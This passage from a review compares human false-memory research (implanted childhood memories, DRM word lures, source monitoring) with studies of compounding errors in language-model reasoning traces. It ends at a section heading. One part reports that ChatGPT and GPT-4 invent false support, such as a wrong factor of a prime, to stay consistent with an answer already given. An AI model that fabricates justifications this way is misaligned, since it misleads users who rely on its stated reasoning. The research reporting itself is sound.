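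Participants can appear to report a memory when they mean only that they believe something happened. Smeets and colleagues asked people about a nonexistent film of the assassination of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn. About two-thirds appeared to report a memory of it, but more detailed questions showed that 80% of them meant only that they believed they had seen it. About 13% of all participants might therefore have had a false recollection, compared with the 67% that a simple questionnaire would suggest.

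Most imagination studies of childhood events measure belief, because participants rate on a 1-to-8 scale whether an event happened, not whether they remember it. In the action experiments, participants say whether they performed, imagined or heard something, which is closer to a test of memory. Researchers who cite both as evidence that imagination "creates memories" combine a small change in belief with a more direct error about the past.

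### How often can researchers implant a childhood memory?

In implantation studies, researchers try to make people remember an entire event that never happened. In the best-known one, which Loftus and Pickrell published in 1995, 24 participants read short accounts of childhood events that a relative had supplied. One account, about the participant getting lost in a shopping mall, was false. About a quarter came to remember it fully or in part.

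According to Dudek and Polczyk, Hyman and Billings used a similar method with students, interviewing them twice about several true events and one false one. When students couldn't recall an event, the interviewers encouraged them to think about it and try to imagine it. About 25% of the students developed a false memory.

These rates alone can't show how much imagining contributed, because participants also received a false account that seemed to come from a relative. To test the effect of imagining, Hyman and Pentland in 1996 asked some students to form and describe a mental image of any event they couldn't recall, while a control group sat and thought quietly. Students who formed images were more likely to develop a memory of the false event.

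Estimates of how often people form false memories of a suggested event vary a good deal. Brewin and Andrews found that an average of 47% of participants had some recollective experience of the event, but only 15% had experiences likely to qualify as full memories. Scoboria, Wade and colleagues (2017) conducted a mega-analysis, which pools the original data from studies instead of their published results. They applied a single coding scheme to reports from 423 participants in eight studies. They classified 30.4% as false memories and found that another 23% of participants had accepted the event to some degree.

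Much of the variation comes from how studies define a false memory. Suppose a participant in a shopping-mall study says she can picture her mother in a red coat, a detail that wasn't in the account she read, but can't tell whether she is remembering it or making it up. The table applies four of the definitions that Brewin and Andrews collected to her report.

| Researchers | What they counted | Likely classification of the red coat |
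|---|---|---|
| Loftus and Pickrell | Full recall, or partial recall, which could include speculation about how the event happened | Partial recall |
| Pezdek, Finger and Hodge | Recall of specific details that were not in the description | Remembered |
| Lindsay and colleagues | A memory if the participant seemed to believe she was remembering, a partial memory if she described only images | Partial memory |
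| Hyman and Pentland | A clear memory if the participant reported the event, added consistent details and stated that it was a memory | No memory, but trying to recover one |

The same statement could therefore count as a false memory in one study but not in another. Definitions that rely on new details are especially weak when researchers have told participants to imagine the event, because a participant may be describing what she pictured without believing it happened.

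Scoboria and colleagues tried to deal with this by having raters check several signs: whether a participant accepted the suggestion and did not reject it, added to it, described images, gave a coherent account, expressed emotion and spoke of remembering. This is stricter than counting any new detail, but it still depends on an observer's judgement of a transcript, and Brewin and Andrews warn that such judgements may not match what participants would report. Brewin and Andrews also required confidence, which probably explains part of the gap between 15% and 30%, though the two reviews also used different data.

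The broader figures are closer, at 47% for some recollective experience and about 53% for any degree of acceptance, but they measure different things. A person can accept that an event happened without recollecting any of it.

The rate also depends on the method. In the mega-analysis, it reached 46.1% when the suggestion included personal details about the participant, the procedure included imagining the event, and there was no photograph of it. This is consistent with a role for elaboration, but the studies differed in other ways too, and participants were not randomly assigned to them. Hyman and Pentland's comparison within one experiment is better evidence that imagining itself matters.

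An implanted memory may also contain some truth. A relative can forget that the participant once got lost as a child, and a participant can borrow details from a similar occasion. Brewin and Andrews note that even participants with "clear" memories sometimes added details from their own lives that didn't fit the suggested event. *Current state of ‘lost in the mall’*, a review for psychologists who testify in court, therefore advises them not to rely on the original study alone and to be ready to answer criticisms of its methods. It also warns that a witness's conviction and emotion don't reliably indicate whether a memory is true.

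## When does elaboration protect human memory, and what explains the difference?

Elaboration can also make memory more accurate. In most experiments that produced false memories, people elaborated on events that hadn't happened. When people instead picture words or sentences they are studying, they often remember them better, and in some experiments they also make fewer errors. But thinking about what several studied items have in common can increase errors. A comparison with language models has to account for all of these results.

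### Remembering a word that wasn't on the list

The Deese-Roediger-McDermott (DRM) task produces false memories within minutes, without misleading questions or repeated imagining. Participants study a list of words related to "sleep", such as "bed, rest, awake, tired, dream". Many people remember "sleep" itself, which psychologists call the critical lure, even though it isn't on the list.

In Roediger and McDermott's 1995 study, participants recalled the lure 40% of the time in one experiment and 55% in another with more lists. They recalled lures about as often as words from the middle of the lists, according to *Encoding strategy affects false recall and recognition*. Recognition tests, in which participants judge whether each word was on a list, show a similar effect. *Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes* (Parks, Yonelinas and Wahlheim, 2026) notes that people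 sometimes accept lures as often as studied words, and often report vividly recollecting the lures. The size of the effect depends heavily on the list. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists in *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, and 60% or more of participants falsely recalled the lure for the most effective ones.

Thinking about the meaning of words on a list can make people more likely to recall related words that were not on it. Toglia, Neuschatz and Goodwin reported in 1999 that people who attended to meaning recalled more of the listed words than people who attended to surface features, but also recalled more of these unlisted words. Thapar and McDermott found the same pattern in 2001. These participants were elaborating on real words while they studied them, so elaborating on accurate material during study is not enough to prevent false memories.

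### When imagining reduces errors

Picturing each listed word has had weaker and less consistent effects. Oliver, Bays and Zabrucky (2016) asked some of their 102 participants to imagine the words and the others only to remember them. Imagining raised correct memory from 83% to 86% and lowered false memory from 27% to 21%, but the drop in false memory was not quite statistically significant. Chang and Pierce (2018), in *Effects of Forming Mental Images on True and False Memories*, cite two earlier studies in which imagining listed words had no effect on false memories.

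Chang and Pierce used unrelated objects instead of associated words. Their 192 students saw each object as a picture, as a word in red letters or as both. Half the students also pictured the object when they saw the word, and visualised the red word when they saw the picture. These students later recognised 85% of the items, compared with 77% for the others. Both groups wrongly accepted about 12% of new items, so imagery improved memory without increasing false recognition.

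Maraver, Lapa and colleagues (2021), in *Imagination Reduces False Memories for Everyday Action Sentences*, studied a more natural kind of error. People who read "The karate champion hit the cinder block" often remember later that the champion broke the block, which is plausible but not in the sentence. In the first experiment, 120 participants read 60 such sentences for 4.5 seconds each and later filled in the missing verbs. People who had imagined the sentences gave a false inference for 36% of them, compared with 49% for people who had memorised them and 46% for people who had only paid attention.

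That experiment favoured the imagery group, which had five free seconds after each sentence while the other groups did arithmetic. A second experiment, with 113 participants, varied the instruction and the free time separately.

| Instruction | Five seconds after each sentence | Correct answers | False inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagine | Blank screen | 46% | 38% |
| Imagine | Arithmetic | 34% | 44% |
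| Memorise | Blank screen | 32% | 45% |
| Memorise | Arithmetic | 29% | 48% |

Overall, imagining reduced false inferences from 47% to 41%. The reduction was statistically significant by a standard test, but in a Bayesian analysis the results were only about 1.5 times as likely if imagining had an effect as if it had none, which Maraver and colleagues regard as inconclusive. The evidence that imagining increased correct answers was much stronger, with a ratio of about 42 rather than 1.5.

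Pictures supplied by the experimenter have had a clearer effect. In several DRM studies that Chang and Pierce describe, participants who saw a line drawing with each word accepted fewer lures than those who saw words alone. Solving anagrams of the listed words can also help. In *Reducing False Recognition in the Deese-Roediger/McDermott Paradigm* (Huff, Bodner and Gretz, 2020), people who solved anagrams recognised more of the listed words than people who read them, and accepted fewer lures of every type tested. Both methods are forms of distinctive encoding, which gives people something specific to remember about each item.

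### Weaker false memories or better checking?

Distinctive encoding could reduce errors by weakening the connections that bring the lure to mind during study, or by giving people details to check during the test. In *Effects of distinctive encoding on correct and false memory*, Huff, Bodner and Fawcett (2014) pooled nine sets of DRM data and used signal detection theory to separate these explanations. The theory distinguishes how strong a memory seems from how much evidence a person needs before saying "yes".

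Their method compares lures from lists that participants studied with lures from lists they didn't study. If z converts a proportion into a position on a standard normal curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1), the two measures are:

d′ = z(share of lures accepted from studied lists) − z(share accepted from unstudied lists)

λ = −z(share of lures accepted from unstudied lists)

A higher d′ means a stronger false memory, and a higher λ means people are stricter about what they accept. On average, distinctive encoding lowered d′ from 1.45 to 0.98 and raised λ from 0.84 to 1.13. These averages imply that acceptance of lures from studied lists fell from about 73% to 44%. The change in strictness alone would have reduced it to about 63%, and the change in memory strength alone to about 56%. Both changes therefore seem to matter, but the weaker false memory contributed somewhat more.

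The λ measure can't show which details people checked, and it can miss checking altogether. In *Getting at the Source of Distinctive Encoding Effects in the DRM Paradigm*, Bodner, Huff and colleagues (2016) asked people about the source of remembered words after they had used distinctive encoding for only some lists. Their answers indicated that they were looking for details of the distinctive task, even though λ had not risen.

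### Four explanations

Source monitoring theory, which Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out in 1993, holds that people have to infer a memory's source from its qualities, because the memory itself doesn't reliably record where it came from. Perceived events usually leave more sensory detail and a clearer sense of time and place, while imagined events leave more traces of the mental effort that produced them. The theory predicts errors when something imagined resembles something perceived, or when people check the source carelessly.

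This explains why imagining an action in sensory detail leads to more false claims of having performed it. *An overview of the neuro-cognitive processes* describes a brain imaging study that offers some support. Participants read words that named objects. Some brain regions, including one that may be involved in visual imagery, were more active for words whose objects participants later wrongly claimed to have seen.

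The theory can also explain how elaboration protects memory. Someone who remembers picturing the listed words can reject "sleep" because no picture comes to mind, a strategy called the distinctiveness heuristic. *When False Recognition Meets Metacognition* (Dodson and Schacter, 2002) tested this strategy by repeating new words during the test, which made them familiar. People who had studied some items as pictures were better at rejecting these words than people who had studied only words, even when pictures made up just a quarter of the items. Their use of the strategy depended on how useful they expected it to be.

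People use memories of their own mental effort in a similar way. Johnson and colleagues found in 1981 that when people mistook a new word for one from the experiment, they were less likely to say they had generated it than that someone had presented it to them, presumably because they expected to remember generating a word. But source monitoring theory alone doesn't explain why "sleep" comes to mind.

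Misattributed familiarity is a simpler explanation. Something that comes to mind easily feels familiar, and people may take that ease as a sign that they experienced it. If so, anything that makes an idea easier to retrieve should increase false memories, even without a vivid image. This fits the small rises in people's confidence that childhood events happened after they imagine them. *Imagination and Memory*, a review of those experiments, found support for both familiarity and source confusion but could not determine which mattered more.

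Protection is harder to explain by familiarity, since there is no obvious reason why picturing "bed" and "rest" would make "sleep" feel less familiar. Dodson and Schacter's participants also rejected words that repetition had made familiar. Familiarity may start an error, but another process must sometimes help people avoid it.

Activation-monitoring theory combines spreading activation with source monitoring. Reading "bed" in a word list partly activates "sleep", and each related word adds to the activation. Participants must then judge whether "sleep" came from the list or from their own thoughts. *Creating False Memories of Words With or Without Recognition of List Items* reports that the activation needs little deliberate thought. The study presented words for 2 seconds, 250 milliseconds or 20 milliseconds each. People falsely recognised related words in every condition, even when they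 couldn't recognise the words on the list.

The theory predicts that thinking about shared meaning will strengthen the lure, and that distinctive details will either weaken it or make it easier to reject. Huff, Bodner and Fawcett's results are consistent with both of these effects of distinctive details. Spreading activation explains less about imagination inflation, because the experimenter has already brought the event to mind by naming it. Monitoring therefore has to explain most of that effect.

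According to fuzzy-trace theory, people store verbatim traces, which record an item's exact wording or appearance, alongside gist traces, which record its meaning. "Sleep" fits the gist of the list, and "broke" fits the gist of the karate sentence, but neither has a verbatim trace. Attending to shared meaning should therefore increase errors, while picturing each item should reduce them if it strengthens verbatim memory. Because verbatim traces fade faster than gist traces, the theory also predicts more errors after a delay, as happened when witnesses included invented events in their accounts weeks later.

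Gist alone can't easily explain how detailed false memories can be. Burns (2007) concluded that lures typically have more item-specific information than the listed words. Imagining a false event also creates a real memory of having imagined it, which should help people reject the event later. Yet repeatedly imagining an action led people to claim more often that they had performed it, so fuzzy-trace theory must include some form of source confusion to explain that result.

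Activation followed by source monitoring explains the widest range of findings here. However, a theory with two processes that can have opposite effects can explain almost any result after the fact. Such a theory is more convincing when researchers measure each process separately, as Huff, Bodner and Fawcett tried to do.

### Which differences between the experiments matter?

In most studies, the truth of an item and the timing of elaboration vary together. Participants usually elaborate on real words while studying them, but on false events after those events supposedly happened. Comparing the two kinds of studies therefore can't show whether truth or timing matters more.

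Maraver and colleagues suggest that truth may matter more. Imagining something might make it easier to retrieve, which would help people remember real items but mislead them about false ones. The brain-imaging result fits this idea, because the imagining took place during study and still led to errors.

That result also shows that what counts as "true" depends on the question a person is later asked. Picturing a dog while reading the word "dog" can help someone remember that the word was on a list, but it can also mislead them when they are asked whether they saw a picture of a dog. Maraver and colleagues did not measure what their participants imagined, but anyone who pictured the block in pieces would presumably have been more likely to remember that the champion broke it.

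Whether a detail describes something real may matter more than who supplies it. In the previous section's experiments on suggested objects, people who generated their own descriptions made more errors than people who read them. But *Acts of generating and their sources* compared images people formed from their own descriptions with images they formed from another participant's, and false recognition was relatively high in every condition except when people used their own descriptions. Generating a description may therefore strengthen memory for a real item in one setting and for a false item in another.

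Whether people focus on distinctive details or shared meaning also matters. Burns found that lures had more item-specific detail when people thought about how the listed words related to one another than when they focused on each word separately. Huff and Bodner's *Distinctive Encoding of a Subset of DRM Lists Yields Not Only Benefits* compared two ways of generating listed words, one focused on individual items and the other on their relationships. When participants generated the words for only some lists and read the rest, the item-specific method led to fewer false recognitions than the relational one. Neither method was much better overall than reading every list, possibly because attention to relationships carried over from the lists they read.

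Some findings about elaboration seem to conflict because the studies used different comparison tasks. Rating how pleasant each word is makes people think about its meaning, so it can increase false recall compared with a task about the word's letters. But compared with ordinary reading, the same rating task can make each word more distinctive and reduce false recognition. Researchers therefore can't predict the effect of more elaboration without specifying what people elaborate on and what the comparison task is.

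### How much does checking the source help?

Asking where a memory came from can make people use evidence they would otherwise ignore. In a 1989 experiment by Lindsay and Johnson, participants saw a picture and then read a description that mentioned things the picture didn't show. When they were asked only whether each thing had been in the picture, they often said yes to things that only the description had mentioned. When they were asked whether each thing came from the picture, the text, both or neither, this effect disappeared.

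DRM errors are harder to remove. Warning people about the effect before they study the words can reduce them, but Gallo, Roediger and McDermott found in 2001 that people still made many errors when the warning came after study. Hicks and Marsh, also in 2001, reported that false recognition was more frequent when participants had to identify a word's source than when they only had to say whether it was old or new. Asking which source a word came from may encourage people to assume it came from one of them.

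In Chang and Pierce's experiment, when the control group had to accept only items they had seen in red letters, they wrongly accepted 39% of those they had seen only as pictures. When they had to accept only items they had seen as pictures, they wrongly accepted just 17% of those they had seen only in red letters. This is probably because people expect to remember a picture, so failing to remember one is stronger evidence that they never saw it than failing to remember red letters is.

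Parks and colleagues offer a way to estimate what source checking changes. Their model gives three ways of responding to a lure. A person may falsely recollect it, reject it by recollecting what they really saw, or rely on how familiar it feels:

probability of accepting a lure = R_f + (1 − R_f − R_r) × F

R_f is the probability of false recollection, and R_r is the probability of rejecting the lure through recollection. F is the probability that the lure feels familiar enough to accept when neither kind of recollection occurs. If R_f is 20%, R_r is 10% and F is 50%, the person accepts 55% of lures. If checking raises R_r to 40% and changes nothing else, acceptance falls to 40%. Acceptance can't fall below 20% unless false recollection also falls.

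The researchers fitted this model to published data from 11 studies. In one, participants studied singular and plural nouns and had to reject words whose form had changed, such as "frogs" after studying "frog". Instructions to attend closely to this difference mainly increased R_r. In a DRM study, lures more closely related to the list produced more false recollection and familiarity but did not change R_r. These separate effects support the distinction between the processes, although the analysis used group averages from experiments that other researchers designed for different purposes.

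### Predictions for other systems

These findings lead to several testable predictions about any system that retrieves information by association and then has to judge where it came from:

- Related material should make the system accept more false items that fit the same theme than unrelated material of equal length does. If both have the same effect, association is not the cause.
- Elaborating a false item should make the system more likely to accept it, while elaborating the true alternative should make it less likely to do so. Equal increases in error would suggest that the amount of elaboration matters more than its content.
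- Details that distinguish one item from its neighbours should reduce errors more than details they share.
- Records of where information came from should help only if the system uses them. A system that can identify its own additions when asked, but still treats them as outside evidence, has a problem with judgement rather than with storage.
- The absence of a detail should help the system reject an item only if it would normally have that detail for a true one.
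- An instruction to check sources should reduce false acceptances more than true ones. If both fall equally, the instruction may only have made the system more cautious.

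## Do early errors in a model's text cause later ones?

Any comparison between a reasoning trace and a false memory assumes that a false claim early in the trace affects what the model generates later. Experiments in several settings support this assumption. For compounding errors to explain why high effort often produces more wrong answers than low effort, the damage would also have to keep growing as the trace gets longer, and the experiments give much less support for that.

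### More claims or less reliable claims?

Suppose that 5% of a model's claims are false and that one error has no effect on the next. The chance of at least one false claim among n claims is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If each claim in a text has an independent 5% chance of being false, the chance that the text contains at least one false claim is 40% for 10 claims and 79% for 30, even though the claims in both texts are equally reliable. A researcher who checked whether a trace contained any error would therefore find a large effect of length, but would find no effect by counting false claims per hundred.

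Error compounding, by contrast, requires that:

P(false | previous claim false) > P(false | previous claim true)

A model's false claims can follow other false claims more often than they follow true ones, even if no error causes another, because errors also cluster on hard topics. Suppose a model writes equally about familiar and obscure topics, and gets 10% of its claims wrong on the familiar ones and 50% wrong on the obscure ones. Within each topic, its errors are independent. Across all of its text, 43% of the claims that follow a false one are false, compared with 24% of those that follow a true one. The ratio is about 1.8 only because a false claim probably comes from an obscure topic, where the next claim is also more likely to be false. To show that one error causes another, researchers have to change the earlier text and see whether the later text changes too.

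### Snowballing

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, introduced the term "hallucination snowballing" for errors that lead a model to make further errors it would otherwise avoid. They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions:

- Is a given number prime? (It always was.)
- Did any US senator represent a given state and attend a given college? (None did.)
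- Does a list of 12 one-way flights connect two given cities? (It never did.)

A wrong answer therefore called for false support, such as a factor of a prime number or a flight that wasn't on the list.

Both models nearly always answered "yes" or "no" before showing any working. ChatGPT answered 40% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 only 17%. In one case, GPT-4 said that 9677 was not prime because it was 13 × 745, which is 9685. In a separate conversation, it correctly rejected 13 as a factor. When the researchers asked the models separately about their false supporting claims, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own as false and GPT-4 recognised 87%.

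A lack of knowledge can't easily explain why a model makes a claim that it rejects a moment later. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models made these claims to stay consistent with an answer they had already given. After a model writes "not prime", the natural continuation is to name a factor, much as a witness in a forced-fabrication experiment has to supply some detail. The two percentages may overstate how often the models recognised their errors, because every claim they had to check was false. A model that tended to answer "no" would have scored well without recognising any errors.

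Snowballing is a reason to let models reason before they answer. When the researchers added "Let's think step by step", the models made no errors on the senator questions, and their error rates fell to 10% or less on primes and 30% or less on flights. But in about 95% of the cases where GPT-4 still failed, its text contained a snowballed claim. In one trace, ChatGPT listed three flights from a city that had only two, then relied on the nonexistent flight in its next step. A model that reasons first has no premature answer to justify, but a false step in its reasoning can similarly lead to more errors.

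### How often does one false claim follow another?

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured the pattern in long factual answers. Four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, answered open-ended prompts on 401 topics. A Claude model then split each answer into claims and searched the web for support for each one. The table shows how often a claim was false or unsupported, depending on the claim before it. It covers only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, which partly controls for topic difficulty.

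| Model | False after a true claim | False after a false claim | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

The relative risk is the second percentage divided by the first. It was higher when Chakrabarti included all answers, ranging from 1.28 for the smallest model to 2.85 for the largest. That difference suggests the difficulty of the topic accounts for much of the clustering. Topic difficulty probably still affects the figures in the table, since an answer with one false claim in eight and an answer with seven both count as mixed. False claims were also more common towards the end of answers, which would place them next to each other even if none caused another.

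The table supports a narrower claim than Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models "snowball mistakes faster". After a false claim, the 8-billion-parameter model was less likely than the smallest one to make another. Its relative risk was higher because its error rate after true claims was lower by an even larger proportion. In each of the three larger models, the error rate was 20 or 21 percentage points higher after a false claim than after a true one.

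Larger models were also mostly more accurate overall. On the same prompts, the share of supported claims rose from 37% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 75% for one with 32 billion parameters. On a set of biographies, the share peaked at 67% for the 14-billion model and was 65% for the 32-billion one. The largest model's error rate rose more steeply within each answer, by about 150%, but this took it from 11% to roughly 28%, while the smallest model started at 63%.

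### How much would this add to a long text?

The figures for Qwen3-8B show how much compounding of this size could matter. Suppose, generously, that the whole difference between 29% and 50% is causal and that only the immediately preceding claim has any effect. If s is the long-run share of false claims, then a share s of claims follow a false one and the rest follow a true one:

s = 0.50s + 0.29(1 − s)

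This gives s = 0.29 / 0.79, or about 37%. If a false claim had no effect on the next one, the share would be 29%, so compounding adds about 8 false claims per 100. It also increases the average run of false claims from 1.4 to 2.

The effect of any one error fades quickly. The claim after a false one has a 50% chance of being false, the next has a 40% chance, and the one after that is back to about 37%. In Chakrabarti's experiments, 256 tokens held about eight claims, which is enough for the error rate to settle. If reasoning traces behaved the same way, GPT-5 mini's high-effort traces, which averaged about 3,300 tokens, would have almost the same error rate as its 300-token traces at low effort.

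Reliability would keep falling with length only if errors accumulated, so that ten earlier errors did more harm than one. Chakrabarti found that false claims became steadily more common as an answer went on, which the simple calculation doesn't predict. Accumulating errors could explain this, but so could the order of the material, since an answer may begin with the best-known facts and move on to obscure ones.

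### An attempt to stop the chain

Chakrabarti also tried to prevent later false claims by altering how models chose their words. A larger model calculated its own probability for each possible next token. For a token x, the disagreement between the two models is:

δ(x) = log p(x) − log p*(x)

Here p is the smaller model's probability and p* is the larger model's. When the smaller model gave an unusually low probability to the token that the larger one ranked first, a program replaced the smaller model's probabilities with:

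q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x))

The average disagreement is μ. The λ term makes tokens less likely if their disagreement is far from that average, and ν keeps the average unchanged. This was meant to remove the more erratic choices without substituting the larger model's answers.

After this change, the share of false claims in the rest of the answer fell by between 35% and 74% across six models from three families, including a fall from 35% to 13% for Qwen3-8B. The answers stayed about the same length and contained a similar number of claims. In four of the models, widening the spread of disagreement instead of narrowing it didn't help, so the benefit didn't come from merely disturbing the text.

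These figures are best cases because Chakrabarti chose the most successful setting for each model after seeing the results. Four of the six models also contributed only about 20 answers each, and the method needs a larger model running at the same time. More importantly, the program intervened at 16 to 48 tokens in a typical answer, so it may have prevented each false claim separately. The experiment shows that changing a few word choices can prevent many false claims, but it doesn't show that earlier false claims would have caused them.

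A second version came closer to testing that. Chakrabarti selected pairs of consecutive false claims and applied the same change only to the words between them. This prevented 21% to 60% of the second claims. But because the second claims were selected for being false, generating the text again would often produce a true claim by chance. For Qwen3-8B, half of the claims after a false one were true without any intervention, and the intervention prevented only 33% to 39%. This is regression toward the mean, which Pezdek and Eddy also raised as an objection to imagination inflation.

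All of these models ran with reasoning turned off, and Chakrabarti excludes reasoning traces from the paper's scope. In a trace, a model can question a claim and withdraw it, whereas a polished answer presents each claim as settled.

### Following errors through a reasoning trace

In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) followed errors through more than 10,000 reasoning traces from three models. A Claude model labeled every sentence for whether it was false or unsupported, and separately for whether the reasoning as a whole had gone wrong by that point.

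| Model | Average sentences per trace | False sentences | Sentences at which the reasoning had gone wrong | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 39% | 59% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18 | 36% | 51% | 67% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32 | 14% | 28% | 48% |

In every model, the reasoning spent more time off course than one would expect from the number of false sentences alone. The researchers also trained a small program to estimate, from a model's internal activity, whether its reasoning was off course. In the examples they present, the estimate rose quickly after an error and fell only after several correct sentences.

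Some of this persistence comes from the labelling. Lu and colleagues told the labelling model whether each final answer was right. If the answer was wrong, the labelling model had to identify where the reasoning failed and mark the trace as still off course at the end. The researchers discarded traces whose labels broke this rule. If the reasoning model corrected one error and later made an unrelated one, the two could therefore be labelled as one long failure.

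The figures for R1-Distill-Llama-8B also suggest that a model can make a false statement in a trace and still reach the right answer. If 14% of sentences were false and the errors were independent, about 99% of 32-sentence traces would contain at least one error. Yet 52% of the model's final answers were correct. Either its errors were concentrated in a minority of traces, as would happen if errors compounded or some questions were harder, or it often reached the right answer despite them. This model wrote the longest traces of the three and had the fewest errors, but the models differ in too many other ways to attribute that to trace length.

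### Giving a model a bad start

Inserting text into a trace is a better test of cause and effect, because researchers can compare the same model on the same question with and without it. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, did this with five R1-Distill models on problems in mathematics, science and programming. They began the models' traces with one of four kinds of text:

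- Empty rambling, such as "Let me break this down step by step", with no content about the problem.
- Reasoning about an unrelated question, for example on photosynthesis in the middle of an algebra problem.
- A solution to a slightly different question, such as finding p(6) when the problem asked for p(8).
- A mistaken solution to the right question, written by a smaller model.

The models could then continue reasoning for as long as they needed. Without any inserted text, each solved more than 70% of the problems on average. All four kinds of insertion lowered accuracy, and in the worst case a model lost 92% of its original score. Mistaken solutions, unrelated reasoning and complete solutions to a different question lowered accuracy the most.

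When the researchers showed the models the same texts separately and asked whether each text was helpful, most models easily identified the rambling and the unrelated reasoning but were much worse at spotting mistaken solutions. As with the false factors of prime numbers, a model could reject a text when asked about it, yet the text still influenced what the model generated next.

Yang and colleagues read 30 traces in which the largest model had failed after a short piece of unrelated reasoning. In 28 of them, the model continued with the unrelated topic. In 29, it appeared to reconsider at some point, but it was checking details of the wrong problem. In 16 of 30 successful traces, the model noticed that it had been working on a different question.

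Telling the models in advance to look for mistakes made almost no difference. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after a mistaken solution, or after a complete solution to a different question, raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points. The models still reached at most about half their normal accuracy.

These results show that earlier text can cause later failure, but they probably overstate how often it does so in ordinary use. The model didn't write the inserted text, and when that text was a full mistaken solution, it already ended in a confident final answer. The text also doesn't have to be false to cause failure. The reasoning about photosynthesis could be accurate, so part of the effect comes from a general tendency to continue whatever is already there.

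*Re²* (2026) cut incorrect solutions short at different points and generated new endings for them. For most of these solutions, keeping just the first 20% made success markedly less likely than starting again, and keeping more made it less likely still. Because the endings were new, this drop isn't just a result of selecting attempts that happened to fail. But a bad opening may contain no false claim and only set out an unpromising method.

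### Why longer traces can be less accurate

If errors accumulate, accuracy should eventually fall as reasoning gets longer. In *When More is Less*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy first rose with length and then fell. They used Qwen2.5 models of different sizes to generate 60 solutions of varying length to each of 30 hard mathematics problems. Accuracy peaked at 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and at 4 steps for the 72-billion-parameter model. For the largest model, solutions of the best length were as much as 40 percentage points more accurate than the longest ones.

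They explain this as a trade-off. Dividing a problem into more steps makes each step easier but adds more chances to make a mistake. If N is the number of steps, their formula is:

accuracy = α × [(1 − E)(1 − σ)]ᴺ

E is the chance of carrying out a step wrongly, which falls as the steps get smaller. σ is the chance of choosing the wrong next step, and α is a constant. Suppose that a model solves a problem in one large step 50% of the time. If it took four medium steps that each succeed 95% of the time, its overall accuracy would be 81%. With twenty small steps that each succeed 98% of the time, its overall accuracy would be 67%.

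In this formula, an error at one step doesn't make errors at later steps more likely. Accuracy falls because every step has to be right, so the independent errors described at the start of this section are enough to produce the inverted U. Wu and colleagues also don't separately model going back to correct an earlier step. *Through the Valley* (2025) points out that Wu and colleagues' detailed analysis of accumulating errors came mainly from small models adding up numbers in short chains. Closed-book questions differ from these sums because a false detail in the trace does no harm unless the answer depends on it.

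Other studies find that long traces are often less accurate, but they don't show that length is the cause. A model may write more because it is already failing. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that, among several traces for the same question, the shortest were up to 34.5 percentage points more accurate than the longest. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that accuracy rises and then falls as traces get longer for DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss.

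The pattern also varies between models. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) divided each model's solutions to a set of mathematics problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from a peak of 93% to 44% in the longest group. Qwen3-30B-Thinking's accuracy in the longest group was 84%, only a few points below its peak. This difference suggests that errors don't inevitably accumulate as text gets longer.

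In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained versions of the same models to write at different lengths, which helps show whether length itself affects accuracy. Accuracy again tended to peak at a middle length. On one set of competition problems, a version of Qwen3-4B scored 24.7% with traces of about 6,600 tokens, while a version that wrote more than 12,000 tokens scored 19.5%.

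Nohara and colleagues also asked each version the same question many times and looked at its most common answer. That answer was right more often as the traces grew longer, even when the average accuracy of single answers had stopped rising or begun to fall. The additional wrong answers therefore varied, so the correct one was often still the most common. Different early errors could lead to different wrong answers, so this result doesn't rule out early errors causing later ones. It does count against the idea that longer reasoning leads a model to one particular false conclusion, at least in mathematics and programming.

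### Compounding against recovery

How much length matters depends on how often a model recovers. Suppose that a trace has a 5% chance of going off course at each step and, once off course, a chance r of returning at each step. The probability that it is off course after n steps is:

0.05 / (0.05 + r) × [1 − (0.95 − r)ⁿ]

| Chance of recovery at each step | Off course after 10 steps | Off course after 30 steps |
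|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 79% |
| 1% | 38% | 70% |
| 10% | 27% | 33% |
| 50% | 9% | 9% |

With no recovery, the results match the chance of at least one error from the first calculation. A 10% chance of recovery removes most of the effect of tripling the length, and a 50% chance removes all of it. Longer reasoning is therefore dangerous mainly when recovery is rare.

A model should recover from an early error most easily when it can check its work against the question, but Yang and colleagues' results show that models can recover poorly even then. Closed-book questions usually allow no such check, so early errors that lead to later ones should do the most harm there.

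In Zhao and colleagues' closed-book experiments, however, accuracy mostly stayed level as reasoning got longer, and the new wrong answers mostly replaced abstentions. Accuracy should have fallen if early errors often ruined reasoning traces that would otherwise have reached the right answer.

Compounding could still have contributed to those extra answers. In the 2005 example, the model guessed first and then added details that seemed to support the guess. Without those details, it might have abstained.

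## Does recalling related facts help a model or mislead it?

A model trying to name an obscure king may first list other kings in its reasoning trace. The list could help it recall the right name, or it could make the model more likely to give one of the wrong ones. The second outcome would be associative drift, in which generated text moves from what the question supports to what is merely related. On simple factual questions, experiments give clearer evidence that recalling related facts helps than that it harms. The best evidence of drift comes from questions about images.

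### Facts that a model has stored but can't produce

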